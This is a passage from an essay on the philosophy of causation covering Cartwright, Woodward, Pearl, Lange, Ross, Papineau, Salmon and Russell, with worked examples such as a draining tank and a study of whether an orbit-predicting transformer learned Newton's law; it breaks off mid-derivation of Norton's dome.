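Cartwright doubts that Theorem 2a helps much in practice. She says a researcher must already know how the right-hand variables affect one another to know what differences to expect among them. The problem disappears if none of these variables causes another. It is also more manageable if the researcher has a hypothesis for every variable, since Cartwright proves that if such a complete set predicts all the differences correctly, every hypothesis in it is correct. Her doubt may be too strong, because an experimenter who can measure all the right-hand variables after each change does not have to work out their differences in advance.

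### When a hidden cause moves in step

Holding the other special causes fixed is harder. The theorem requires this for the whole system, including the special causes of variables the researcher has never thought of. Cartwright illustrates the danger with two effects of a hidden common cause. If the hidden cause affects the first with weight a and the second with weight b, and all the special causes are uncorrelated with variance 1, regressing the second on the first gives a slope of ab/(1 + a²). When a = 1 and b = 2, this is 1, the same slope as in the forecaster's equation.

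If u alone varies, the forecaster's equation fails. But in the last row of the table, the front happens to strengthen at the same time. The dial and the storm both rise by 2, exactly as S = B + R predicts, and a false causal claim passes. (Cartwright's own formula for the coincidence differs slightly, because she compares the change in the second effect with the change in u alone.)

Woodward's condition M4 forbids correlations of this kind. Repeatedly setting the dial at random makes them unlikely to last but does not rule them out. Cartwright points out that coincidences occur even when someone varies a cause arbitrarily, and that placebo effects and experimenters' biases make truly arbitrary variation hard to achieve.

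### Must causes be separately changeable?

Laws can be replaced one at a time only if the causal system is modular, and values can be varied one at a time only if it is epistemically convenient. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, calls both conditions "modularity", but argues against the claim that every causal system is epistemically convenient. She finds versions of that claim in Woodward, Pearl, the philosopher Daniel Hausman and several economists.

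Her main counterexample is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it completes a circuit, a magnet pulls back a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever then moves, opening the rack and breaking the circuit. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. She also imagines a bomb that nobody can defuse, and a device whose parts work only in a vacuum, inside a cover that nobody can pierce without affecting all of them. If causation required separate causes, either such devices would be impossible or the steps inside them would not be causal, even if each passed energy to the next. She finds it odd, too, that whether one thing causes another should depend on how the first came about.

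Hausman's defence, as Cartwright reports it, is that the lever's movement is only part of the cause. The complete cause includes helping factors, such as the bolt, and the absence of disturbances, and different effects are unlikely to share all of these. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the toaster one of that design, not a cause at work within it. Even if the bolt were a cause, it would not vary in the way the theorems need. It is always in place in toasters that match the design. A factory will make some toasters with loose bolts, but these may tend to have other faults too. Disturbances don't help the defence either, because they often destroy the relation between lever and rack instead of adding to the rack's movement.

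Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, sets a weaker requirement than Hausman does. He asks only that it be possible in principle to change how one component behaves without changing the others. In his example of a block sliding down a slope, grease would change the friction but not the pull of gravity. If two supposed components cannot be changed separately, he takes that as a sign that the mechanism has been divided up wrongly.

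This works quite well for the toaster. Holding the rack still would also stop the lever, so there is a case for treating the two as one rigid part. Removing the bolt would change how the rack behaves, but the lever could go on as before. The toaster may therefore be modular even though it is not epistemically convenient. The sealed device is harder for Woodward, since piercing the cover changes every law inside it. He would have to appeal to an intervention that nobody could perform, and Cartwright sees no reason to assume that the right replacement laws are always possible. Woodward's answer may also make modularity irrefutable, if he can explain every apparent failure by saying that someone chose the wrong parts.

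Cartwright argues that causal knowledge can be useful even without separate causes, because researchers can subtract the influence of other routes if they know its size. Suppose that assigning patients to treatment raises the level of a drug in their blood by 2 units and their recovery score by 10 points, and that feeling cared for accounts for 4 of the points. The drug then adds (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points per unit. If the assignment had no side-effects, the number to subtract would be zero, but the researchers would have to know that too. Doctors deal with the placebo effect by giving the control group a similar-looking treatment, not by looking for a way to deliver the drug unnoticed. But the placebo example also fits Woodward's view. Patients in both groups feel cared for, so switching from placebo to drug can affect recovery only through the drug, as his condition M3 requires.

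### Pearl's challenge and the causal Markov condition

Pearl tests causal claims by replacing laws. In Cartwright's account, he argued that without modularity, questions about what would have happened if a variable had been different would be ambiguous, because nobody could say what else should stay fixed. She answers that any rule that always gives a yes or a no removes the ambiguity. If one cause completely determines two effects, the rule might be that the first effect could have differed only if the cause had, so the second would have differed too. That answer is sensible for some purposes, but it doesn't show whether the first effect causes the second.

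Pearl (2010), in *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning "Causal Pluralism"*, asked her for one problem, preferably with no more than ten variables, that his structural models could not express and solve. The toaster example suggests why such a challenge may not settle the matter. Pearl can write an equation in which the lever sets the rack's position, replace it with one that keeps the rack still, and conclude that the lever moves anyway. This answer is definite, but it is true of a toaster without its bolt and false of an intact one, so someone who wants to know about the intact toaster needs a different model.

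A related dispute concerns the causal Markov condition, which many methods of causal inference assume. Under this condition, once someone knows a variable's causal parents, nothing except its effects gives further information about it. This is why the dial doesn't help a forecaster who knows the air pressure. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that giving up the condition means giving up the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, a reprint of comments from 2002, Cartwright (2009) opposes all three.

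Suppose, as a possible exception, that a cause produces both of two effects half the time and neither otherwise. If the effects were independent given the cause, they would occur together only a quarter of the time. Yet people could still use the cause to bring about both effects more often. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accept that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuild it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations would conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

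Cartwright (2006) remained unconvinced in *From metaphysics to method*. She argues that their premise is that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects. She also considers the proof invalid, and says that causal claims can be testable in the way they want without the Markov condition. The expectation about spontaneous correlations is reasonable, but it is a further assumption about the world that the usefulness of causes does not guarantee. Theorem 1 depends on a similar assumption, though only for exact relations.

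### Capacities and the right kind of variation

On Cartwright's positive view, causal laws like S c= 2A + e are not fundamental. They arise when things with stable capacities are in a stable arrangement, and they last only as long as the arrangement does. A thing has a capacity if it makes the same contribution to an effect across a wide range of arrangements, whatever the overall result. For example, gravity pulls a block down a given slope with the same force whether the block slides or friction holds it in place. One cause can also have several capacities for the same effect. Giving patients a drug, for instance, can help them both chemically and by making them hopeful.

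This explains why Cartwright finds it natural to talk of replacing a law, since someone only has to rearrange the parts. She remarks that philosophers who test causal claims by supposing a law replaced seem to be committed to something like her view. Her view also fits her caution about generalizing. In *How the laws of physics still lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she says she is willing to generalize from what has proved to work, and calls any broader induction "a kind of leap of faith".

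An appeal to capacities still relies on invariance, however. If gravity makes the same contribution in many arrangements, that contribution has background stability, and researchers have to find out how far the stability extends. Cartwright and Woodward disagree mainly about what must be stable. Woodward thinks it is a relation between variables, while Cartwright thinks it is what each cause contributes and that the relation may disappear when the parts of the arrangement move.

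Neither theorem requires a person to do the varying. A worn spring could change the barometer's reading as well as a person turning the dial could, provided that it didn't affect the other causes of storms. Cartwright concludes that tests of causation need "the right kind of variation, no more and no less", and that manipulation matters only as a fallible way of getting it. Woodward can agree, since he counts natural experiments as interventions. Cartwright admits that she doesn't know how to tell, in a real experiment, whether a change has replaced a law or only altered a value under the existing laws. Invariance is a good test of causation if nailing down the dial counts as abolishing the barometer's law, but nailing it down might instead count as adding one more influence on the reading, and then every true equation will pass the test.

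## The constraint view: what holds a relation fixed while a system changes

Cartwright thinks a causal law lasts only as long as the arrangement of parts that gives rise to it. The constraint view concerns what keeps such an arrangement, or anything else, fixed while other things vary, and whether what keeps it fixed is itself a cause. Philosophers disagree about the second question, which a tank of water can illustrate.

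### A tank with a drain

Water enters the tank at rate Q and leaves through a hole in the bottom at rate k√h, where h is the depth and k depends on the size of the hole. If the floor of the tank has an area of 1, the depth changes at the rate

dh/dt = Q − k√h

The depth h stops changing when the outflow equals the inflow Q, at h = (Q/k)². With k = 2, an inflow of 4 gives a depth of 4, and an inflow of 6 gives a depth of 9. Someone who knew nothing about the drain could fit the curve h = Q²/4 to readings like these. The curve would pass Woodward's test, because turning the tap to 5 would bring the depth to 6.25.

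Suppose the inflow is 4 and somebody widens the drain, so that k = 4. The depth is still 4 at that moment, so water leaves at a rate of 4 × 2 = 8 while only 4 comes in. The level drops, and the outflow drops with it, until the depth is 1 and the outflow is 4 again. The fitted curve still predicts a depth of 4 for this inflow.

| Inflow Q | k | Outflow at rest | Depth at rest | Depth on the fitted curve |
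|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.25 | 9 |

The curve describes a causal relation with poor background stability. It depends on the drain but doesn't include it as a variable, much as Galileo's law depends on the earth's mass. Updating k makes the full equation correct again.

Mass balance needed no update, because water does not appear or vanish inside the tank. The outflow at rest therefore equals the inflow in every row. If an engineer's readings seemed to violate this, she would look for a leak. The drain also stayed fixed while the inflow varied, but only because nobody had altered it yet, whereas nobody can alter mass balance.

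### Lange: limits on every possible cause

The philosopher Marc Lange reserves the word "constraint" for principles like mass balance. His main example in *Explanations by Constraint* (2023) is energy conservation. Lange argues that if conservation is a constraint, every actual force conserves energy because energy must be conserved, and energy would have been conserved even if there had been a further kind of force. This explains why an isolated system has the same total energy as it had an hour ago. Lange calls this explanation non-causal because it does not describe what caused what. In his view, if conservation is a constraint, it would be wrong to explain the constant total by listing the forces at work in the system and showing that each conserves energy, because that makes the agreement among the forces look like a coincidence.

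Lange makes stronger necessity precise with what he calls a stable set. Roughly, a set of truths is stable if all of them would still have held under any supposition logically consistent with them all. The laws of nature form such a set, but the facts about where cats are do not. Lange might say that he cannot walk round his block today without passing a cat, but he could have done so if a loud noise had scared the cats away. The conservation laws may form a smaller stable set within the laws, since they would have held even if the laws for particular forces had been different. The truths of mathematics may form an even smaller one. Of any two stable sets, one contains the other, so they form a hierarchy, and on Lange's account the members of a smaller set have a stronger kind of necessity.

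This is invariance under an unusually wide class of changes, including changes to the laws of nature. The difficulty is that no experiment can add a new fundamental force. Lange suggests that energy conservation might follow from a symmetry requiring causal laws to treat all moments alike. But the derivation also requires every force to fit a mathematical framework known as Hamiltonian dynamics. A critic could ask why that framework should be any more necessary than the forces that happen to fit it. Lange is careful to say what follows if conservation is a constraint, and he reports that physicists often take it to be one.

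Two of his mathematical examples are easier to assess. A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that such a walk is possible only if none or two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. According to Lange, people failed at these tasks because the tasks were impossible, whatever their other circumstances.

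He adds that such explanations offer no obvious variables to change. That seems true of the arithmetic but not of the number of strawberries. With a 24th strawberry, each child would get eight. Adding a bridge between any two pieces of land in Königsberg would leave only two pieces with an odd number of bridges, which would make the walk possible. Someone can intervene on the number of strawberries or bridges, but not on the mathematics that connects those numbers to success or failure.

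### Ross: constraints that are causes

In *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, the philosopher Lauren Ross argues that some constraints are causes. For example, a large blood clot that forms in a leg vein may travel to the lung and block a vessel there. It lodges in the lung rather than the liver or the arm because the leg veins lead to the lung, where the vessels narrow and trap it. Whether a blockage occurs depends on the clot, but if the vessels had connected differently, the blockage would have been somewhere else. The layout of the vessels therefore makes a difference to where the blockage occurs, so it passes Woodward's test for a cause.

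Ross compares this with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A switch is wired to either a bell or a light bulb. Flipping the switch determines when something happens, and the wiring determines whether the bell rings or the bulb flashes. Dretske called the switch a triggering cause and the wire a structuring cause.

Ross gives causal constraints four marks:

- They limit the possible values of whatever needs explaining.
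- They are external to the process they limit, as a vessel is to the blood in it.
- Scientists regard them as relatively fixed, because they change more slowly than the other factors or are harder to change.
- They guide the outcome without triggering it.

The third mark helps to explain why people overlook constraints. In Ross's example of diet, many people on low incomes live far from any shop that sells fresh food, with few buses and little time or money. These conditions limit what they can choose to eat, but when people on low incomes are more likely to eat unhealthily, it is tempting to put this down to their choices.

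The drain has all four marks as long as nobody touches it. When somebody widens it, though, the widening triggers the fall in the water level. The same drain is a constraint when we explain why yesterday's inflow led to yesterday's depth, and a trigger when we explain why the depth fell this morning. "Constraint" in Ross's sense therefore describes the role something plays over a certain period, and a list of causal constraints would have to state the period.

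Ross and Lange disagree less than they seem to, because they define "constraint" differently. The layout of someone's veins does not belong to a stable set, so it is not a constraint in Lange's sense. Ross (2020), in *The explanatory nature of constraints*, recognizes law-based and mathematical constraints alongside causal ones. She rejects the claim that constraints are never causes, but that claim is plausible only on Lange's narrower definition. Explaining the water level in the tank requires both causal and non-causal constraints. Mass balance explains why the outflow must equal the inflow when the level is steady, but it is compatible with any depth. The size of the drain explains why the water settles at one depth and not another.

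Winning, in *Mechanistic Causation and Constraints*, gives constraints a more basic role than either of them does. He thinks constraints are a fundamental part of the world and that the causal powers of mechanisms depend on them. One of his reasons is that biologists divide a mechanism into parts according to what they want to explain, but causation should not depend on anyone's interests. If he is right, causal constraints are not a special type of cause, because causes depend on constraints.

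### The light-speed limit

Woodward uses the light-speed limit to show that stability is not enough for causation, since even the most stable generalizations need not be causal. Nothing people or nature could do would accelerate a material object past the speed of light, but the law is not causal because it only rules out a change and does not relate one change to another.

To test the law that no material object travels faster than light as a causal claim, someone would have to change a variable and have the law predict a different outcome as a result. The only candidate is whether something is a material object. A spot of light from a rotating lamp, for example, is not a material object, and it can sweep across a distant surface faster than light because nothing actually travels from one point on the surface to the next. Woodward doubts that it makes sense to speak of turning such a spot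 into a material object. Even if it did, the law would not predict any change in speed, because it makes no prediction about the speed of things that are not material objects.

The law of gravitation is also extremely stable, but it does relate changes. The fitted curve for the tank relates changes too, although drilling a hole in the tank can make it false. A generalization's stability therefore does not determine whether it is causal.

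### Wigner: invariance as a condition of finding laws

Some invariances matter instead because people could hardly discover laws without them. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who received a Nobel Prize in 1963 partly for his work on symmetry, named three levels of physical knowledge in the title of his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles*. Laws connect events, and invariance principles specify which changes make no difference to the laws. In a passage quoted in *Learning Symmetry from Eugene P. Wigner*, he compared laws of nature to legal ones, which regulate behaviour under certain conditions and "leave much freedom otherwise". The tank's equation, for instance, fixes how fast the depth changes but leaves open the starting amount of water and how far the tap is turned, which are the things an intervention can change.

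Wigner regarded invariance in space and time as almost a precondition for discovering laws. If the time a stone takes to fall ten metres varied from day to day and town to town without any pattern, nobody could learn anything by repeating the experiment. Every experiment that compares two cases assumes that the difference in date or place does not by itself affect the result. Invariance principles therefore play a different role from causal relations, because experimenters must rely on invariance principles to find causal relations.

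### Do physical constraints deserve the name "causal"?

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem counts any general constraint on change as causal, including conservation laws and symmetries, as Farr (2021) explains in *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem*. She excludes only purely mathematical constraints, which have nothing to do with time. One of her examples is the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in the same state. Physicists use it to explain what happens to white dwarf stars, and Lange and others cite it as a source of non-causal explanations. Ben-Menahem replies that mathematics alone could never establish the principle, and that it rests on causal considerations, such as limits on how fast influences can travel.

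Farr points out that her rule is hard to apply. In a universe that allowed time travel, a traveller who set out to kill her younger self would have to fail, because that universe's history must be consistent. This is a limit on what can happen over time, yet philosophers often give it as an example of a non-causal explanation. Farr also wonders whether the dispute is just about a word.

The disagreement between Ben-Menahem and Lange is largely verbal. They could agree on every fact about energy conservation, including that nobody can intervene on it, and still disagree about whether to call it causal. But Woodward's narrower use of the word marks a distinction that people need for practical purposes. Someone who wants less water in a tank can widen the drain, but she cannot change mass balance.

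### When a system holds itself steady

A tank can also keep its own depth fixed. Suppose a float valve keeps opening the tap while the depth is below 4 and keeps closing it while the depth is above 4. If the size of the drain varies slowly, the valve has to keep the inflow Q close to k√4, or 2k. Q is then about 4 when k is 2 and about 8 when k is 4, and the depth hardly changes.

The inflow still affects the depth, as anyone can confirm by disconnecting the valve and turning the tap by hand. But records of the working tank show almost no correlation between inflow and depth. They show a nearly perfect correlation between the drain and the inflow, although the drain affects the inflow only through the depth.

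Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, explains why. The valve makes the inflow change at a rate that depends on how far the depth is from 4. Over a long enough period, a quantity that varies smoothly within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change. So the inflow is uncorrelated with the small errors in depth that drive it. Kennaway simulated a controller whose output O has to cancel a disturbance D. O changes at the rate −100P, where P is the sum of O and D. The correlation was 0.002 between O and P and 0.043 between P and D, both too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between O and D, which have no direct causal link, was −0.999.

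Many methods of causal inference assume faithfulness, roughly that causally connected variables are correlated unless the structure of the causal graph implies otherwise. The usual defence is that an exception would require two influences to cancel exactly, which would be a fluke. But control systems, such as those in a thermostat or a warm-blooded animal, exist to cancel disturbances. Kennaway points out that collecting more data does not help and that small changes to the system's settings leave the cancellation in place. This is consistent with the claim that causal relations are invariant, since the equation for the depth is the same with or without the valve. However, anyone who looks for invariant relations only among correlated variables will miss some of them.

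Even without a valve, some of the tank's causal relations can't be seen once it has settled. After somebody widened the drain, the outflow rose from 4 to 8 and then returned to 4. Someone who measured the outflow only when the tank was settled would conclude that the size of the drain has no effect on it. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) shows the same behaviour in simulations of a filling bathtub, a viral infection and a network of chemical reactions.

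*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) uses the bathtub for a related warning. Intervening on the equations of a settled system can give a different answer from intervening first and then letting the system settle. At rest, the tank satisfies two equations: outflow = Q and h = (outflow/k)². Suppose that k is 2, the tap supplies 4, and somebody keeps the depth at 9 by topping up the tank with a bucket. The outflow is then 2 × √9 = 6, because the depth drives the water through the drain. If the second equation were read as a structural equation in which the outflow determines the depth, the predicted outflow would still be 4.

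### Choosing rate equations by their stability

These problems are a reason to study how a system changes as well as where it settles. In *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2018) propose a way to choose an equation for the rate at which a target quantity changes. They assume that this rate depends on the target's causal parents in the same way in every experiment, though the parents themselves may behave differently across experiments.

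The method fits two curves to the measurements from each experiment. Curve A is simply a smooth line through the data. Curve B is also smooth, but its slopes have to match those that a candidate equation predicts when its coefficients come from all the other experiments. If E is a curve's average squared distance from the measurements, the candidate's score is the average over the data series of

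(E for curve B − E for curve A) / E for curve A

A low score means the equation fits well and its coefficients carry over between experiments. In the tank, dh/dt = Q − 2√h would get a low score as long as the experiments varied only the inflow. If one of them used a wider drain, the score would rise, and a better equation would need to include the drain's size as a variable.

Pfister and colleagues tried the method on measurements of 411 substances in cells, taken at eleven points in time under five experimental conditions. A standard method that minimized error alone produced a ten-term equation that fitted the data better than the stable equation, with an error of 0.83 against 0.96. When they estimated the coefficients from four of the conditions and predicted the fifth, the error was 1.41 for the stable equation and 2.95 for the ten-term one. A three-term alternative did even worse, at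 3.45, so having too many terms cannot fully explain the larger errors. In this comparison, however, they had already used all five conditions to select the form of the equations, so the fifth was not entirely new to either method.

*Discovering Physics Laws of Dynamical Systems via Invariant Function Learning* (2025) relaxes the strong assumption that one complete equation holds in every experiment by letting the equations differ in form. For example, one pendulum swings with friction and another gets a push, and the method is meant to extract the natural motion they share. It requires the extracted part to be independent of the environment. This requirement can only separate out what varies between environments, so if every pendulum in the data had the same friction, friction would look like part of the law.

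### Has a network that predicts orbits found the force law?

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planets' positions in new systems.

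They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small set of new examples) to report the force on each planet. It did poorly on our own solar system. They next fine-tuned it on a larger collection of systems and searched for a formula to summarize its answers. Five samples produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was feasible. Three language models from 2025 also mostly did badly on a smaller version of the task.

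In one of two replies published in 2026, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues blame the fine-tuning. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a linear readout, a weighted sum of its internal activity. The readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91 across 50 test sets, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. They found that the star had the same mass throughout the fine-tuning data, so the network could reduce its error there while losing information about distance and speed. This criticism applies better to the test on our solar system than to the larger test, for which Vafa and colleagues describe sampling stars of different masses. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer of the network to read by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which probably inflates the correlation. The readout shows only that the network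 contains information about the force. Showing that the network uses this information to predict orbits would require intervening on its internal activity and checking whether the predictions change.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network never fully learned which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. With 100 positions, a network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two the reverse was true. The network with the longer history made better predictions, so training for accuracy does not particularly favour Newton's approach over Kepler's.

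Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would predict better in situations unlike those in its training. Their set-up gives some reason to doubt this, because the star had the same mass in every orbit they used. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star. If the star were heavier, the network with the short history could not detect the change, and its predictions would be wrong for the same reason as those of the curve fitted to the tank before somebody widened the drain.

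## Rival views: causation as regularity, as physical process, or as absent from physics

Interventionist accounts of causation concern what would happen if something changed a variable. Many philosophers have instead wanted an account based on what actually happens. Some look for causation in the pattern of events, and others in a physical process that runs from cause to effect. Sceptics answer that fundamental physics describes both the pattern and the processes without any need for causes.

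### From regularities to laws

On the regularity view that goes back to Hume, one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. But day always follows night, and night does not cause day. John Stuart Mill therefore added a condition, which Russell (1912) quotes in *On the Notion of Cause*, that we must believe the sequence will continue "as long as the present constitution of things endures". By "constitution" Mill meant the basic laws of nature. Those laws would allow the sun to burn out, and then day would not follow night. Mill's condition requires the sequence to continue even if background conditions change, so even this classic regularity theory depends on more than what actually happens.

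David Lewis tried to explain laws without that extra element. For him, the laws are the generalizations in whichever summary of the world's whole history best combines simplicity with informativeness. That summary would include the law of gravitation but not a fact about the dimes in Clinton's pocket. However, someone who knows the laws may still not know which events are causes. If every barometer worked perfectly, storms would always follow falling dials, and the laws would explain why, even though the dials don't cause the storms.

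### Reading causes off correlations

Epidemiologists and social scientists often infer causes from correlations, without an experiment. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) asks what causation must be like for this to work. Such inferences rest on what he calls bridge principles, which connect correlations with causes. One, Reichenbach's Principle, is that two correlated quantities must be causally linked, meaning that one causes the other or they have a common cause. Another is faithfulness, which here means that uncorrelated quantities are not causally linked. Control systems violate faithfulness.

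Suppose that anxiety and weight are uncorrelated among British adults, but each is correlated with blood pressure. By Reichenbach's Principle, blood pressure is causally linked to both. It cannot affect anxiety, because then whatever linked weight to blood pressure would also link weight to anxiety, and faithfulness rules out a causal link between uncorrelated quantities. It cannot affect weight for the same reason. So anxiety and weight must both affect blood pressure, unless the study has left out a common cause. Social class, for instance, might make people anxious and also raise their blood pressure. The researchers therefore have to include every common cause of the quantities they study, but they can leave out other causes and intermediate steps.

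The forecaster could have used similar reasoning instead of nailing down the dial. The barometer's errors are correlated with its readings but not with storms. If the readings caused storms, the errors would affect storms too, and faithfulness would lead us to expect a correlation between errors and storms. So if Papineau is right, contrasting causation with "mere correlation" is misleading, because a large enough pattern of correlations may reveal causes even though a single correlation is little evidence of them.

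Papineau once held that causation is nothing more than such a pattern. He now rejects this view because a causal structure can produce correlations that mask it. In an example he takes from Germund Hesslow, birth control pills can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Suppose that the pills directly add 2 cases per 10,000 women, that pregnancy adds 10, and that the pills lower the proportion of women who become pregnant by 20 percentage points. The pills then prevent 0.2 × 10 = 2 cases, as many as they add, so the overall correlation between pills and thrombosis is zero. Since pills and thrombosis are each still correlated with pregnancy, the bridge principles would lead a researcher to conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

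Papineau's new theory is based on the laws behind the correlations. In this theory, X causes Y if X comes before Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose noise terms, like e and u in the barometer example, are independent. If W is weight, A anxiety and H blood pressure, the law for blood pressure might be H = W + A + e, with W, A and e independent. He calls this "a return to a regularity theory", and it is compatible with Lewis's account of laws. Independence is supposed to supply the direction of causation. The barometer's law B = A + u, where A is air pressure, has independent terms on the right, but the rearranged law A = B − u does not, because B depends on u.

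Independence alone is not enough, however. If W, A and e follow normal distributions with variance 1, the following reversed system has independent noise terms H, r and s, and it implies exactly the same correlations as the original:

W = H/3 + r

A = H/2 − W/2 + s

| | Original system | Reversed system |
|---|---|---|
| Why W and A are uncorrelated | Neither affects the other | Two influences cancel exactly |
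| If an intervention raises W by 1 | H rises by 1, A does not change | H does not change, A falls by ½ |

An invariance theorist can say that the second row makes the reversed system false. Papineau would treat that system as an artificial construction. He thinks that some such systems are not really lawlike and that others break down when researchers try to add further quantities. The exact cancellation is suspicious, but he has already used the pills example to argue that exact cancellations are possible. He therefore needs a reason to exclude this one without relying on what would happen under intervention.

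Papineau has a good objection to Woodward in return, which is that "intervention" is just a technical term for describing the correlation that remains when the other causes of the outcome are held constant. It has no special connection with human action, since most actions are not interventions. Choosing an expensive school, for example, is not usually an intervention, because wealthy parents are more likely to choose one and their wealth also affects their children's exam results. The pills are a problem for Woodward too, because giving them to women at random would leave the rate of thrombosis unchanged. Woodward answers that a second intervention could hold pregnancy fixed, and the pills would then add their 2 cases per 10,000. This gives the right result, although Papineau cites the philosopher Michael Strevens, who argues that Woodward must still assume that no other effects cancel out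 in the second test.

### Causation as a physical process

A rotating lamp in the middle of a circular building sends pulses of light to the wall. Each pulse is a causal process, but the spot of light moving round the wall is a pseudo-process, because nothing travels with it. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, says he first drew this distinction by asking whether a process can carry a mark. A red filter near the lamp turns a pulse red all the way to the wall, while one at the wall colours the spot only as it passes the filter.

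Cartwright found a counterexample. Suppose that just before the spot reaches the filter on the wall, someone else puts a red lens on the lamp. The spot stays red after it passes the filter, as if it were carrying the mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add that the spot would have stayed white without the filter. His theory now depended on claims about what would have happened, which he had hoped to avoid. He later decided that the capacity to carry a mark is "merely a symptom" of something the process transmits.

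Phil Dowe proposed that this something is a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge, whose total stays the same in a closed system. In Dowe's theory, a causal interaction is a meeting of two objects' paths in which they exchange a conserved quantity. Salmon accepted this but revised Dowe's definition of a causal process. In his version, an object's path is a causal process if the object transmits a conserved quantity, meaning that it keeps the quantity along the way without an exchange that replenishes it. The lit patch of wall always has energy, but the moving spot fails this test because the lamp keeps supplying that energy. Salmon also preferred quantities that stay the same when the observer's frame of reference changes, which is invariance under a change of description rather than under intervention. Charge is invariant in this sense, but momentum is not, since a train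 has momentum relative to someone on the platform but none relative to its passengers.

The theory handles collisions well. Dowe's standard example is a tennis ball bouncing off a brick wall. In one of Salmon's examples, a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window almost simultaneously. A 0.15 kg baseball moving at 40 m/s has a momentum of 6 kg m/s, while the molecule's is about 2 × 10⁻²³ kg m/s. Only the baseball could have given the flying glass its momentum, so we can identify it as the cause without considering whether the window would have broken without it.

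The process view is much less successful at identifying which features of a process matter. When Mr Jones swallows his birth control pills, they exchange energy with his stomach, and an unbroken process connects him to the same man a year later, but the pills are irrelevant to his not being pregnant. Salmon hopes that specifying the transmitted quantity will help with relevance. That works for the glass, but no conserved quantity corresponds to being pregnant. Absences, such as a lack of food, are also a problem because they transmit nothing. Lupher (2009), in *A physical critique of physical causation*, adds that the theory cannot account for static interactions, such as a shelf holding up a book, where the book's momentum stays at zero.

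In *The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended*, Dowe (2000) insists that his theory is mainly an empirical analysis of causation, not a conceptual one. It aims to identify what causation is in the actual world, much as chemists discovered what water is. This weakens objections that rely on how people talk, but it does not answer Woodward's complaint that if causation is the transfer of energy and momentum, Salmon must explain why experiments are a good way to discover causes and which experiments to do. A drug trial, for example, compares recovery rates without measuring energy.

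A process theorist could reply that an intervention introduces a difference at one end of a process, which carries it to the other. This is plausible for a collision, but many drugs help patients recover by blocking a harmful process, and the trial detects these drugs just as well. The trial measures how recovery depends on treatment. When something does pass from cause to effect, the process view can still explain why the dependence exists, which Woodward's conditions on interventions do not.

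### Physics without causes

Russell thought philosophers should stop using the word "cause". He pointed out that it never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy, and he compared the law of causality to the monarchy, which survives because people wrongly suppose it does no harm. His argument starts from the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may overturn the machine before the ticket comes out. A description of the cause would therefore guarantee the ticket only if it included everything nearby that might interfere. But the more it includes, the less likely that cause is to occur again.

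Physicists use differential equations instead. Suppose that a stone near the ground is 15 metres up and rising at 10 metres per second. In round numbers, and ignoring the air, gravity changes its velocity by 10 metres per second downwards every second, so its height s seconds from now is

15 + 10s − 5s²

Setting s to 1 puts the stone 20 metres up one second from now, and setting s to −1 puts it on the ground one second ago. Russell concluded that the future determines the past in exactly the same sense as the past determines the future. He still accepted invariance, since in his view it is the differential equation that stays constant in science, and it holds at every time. Invariance over time is therefore compatible with there being no causes, so a defender of the strong thesis has to rely specifically on invariance under intervention.

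Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, updates the argument with a dilemma. If the claim that cause and effect govern nature limits what a science may contain, scientists have so far overturned every version of it. Newton thought that causes could not act at a distance, but later physicists accepted that gravity did. Quantum theory then undermined the idea that causes determine their effects. If the claim sets no limits, it is empty praise. Norton thinks the Salmon–Dowe theory is the best guide to which processes in present physics to label "causal", but he sees no reason to expect future physics to conform to it.

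He argues that even Newton's physics allows events without causes. A mass sits at the top of a frictionless dome, shaped so that at a distance r from the top the outward force is √r. For a mass of 1, Newton's second law requires

d²r/dt² = √r

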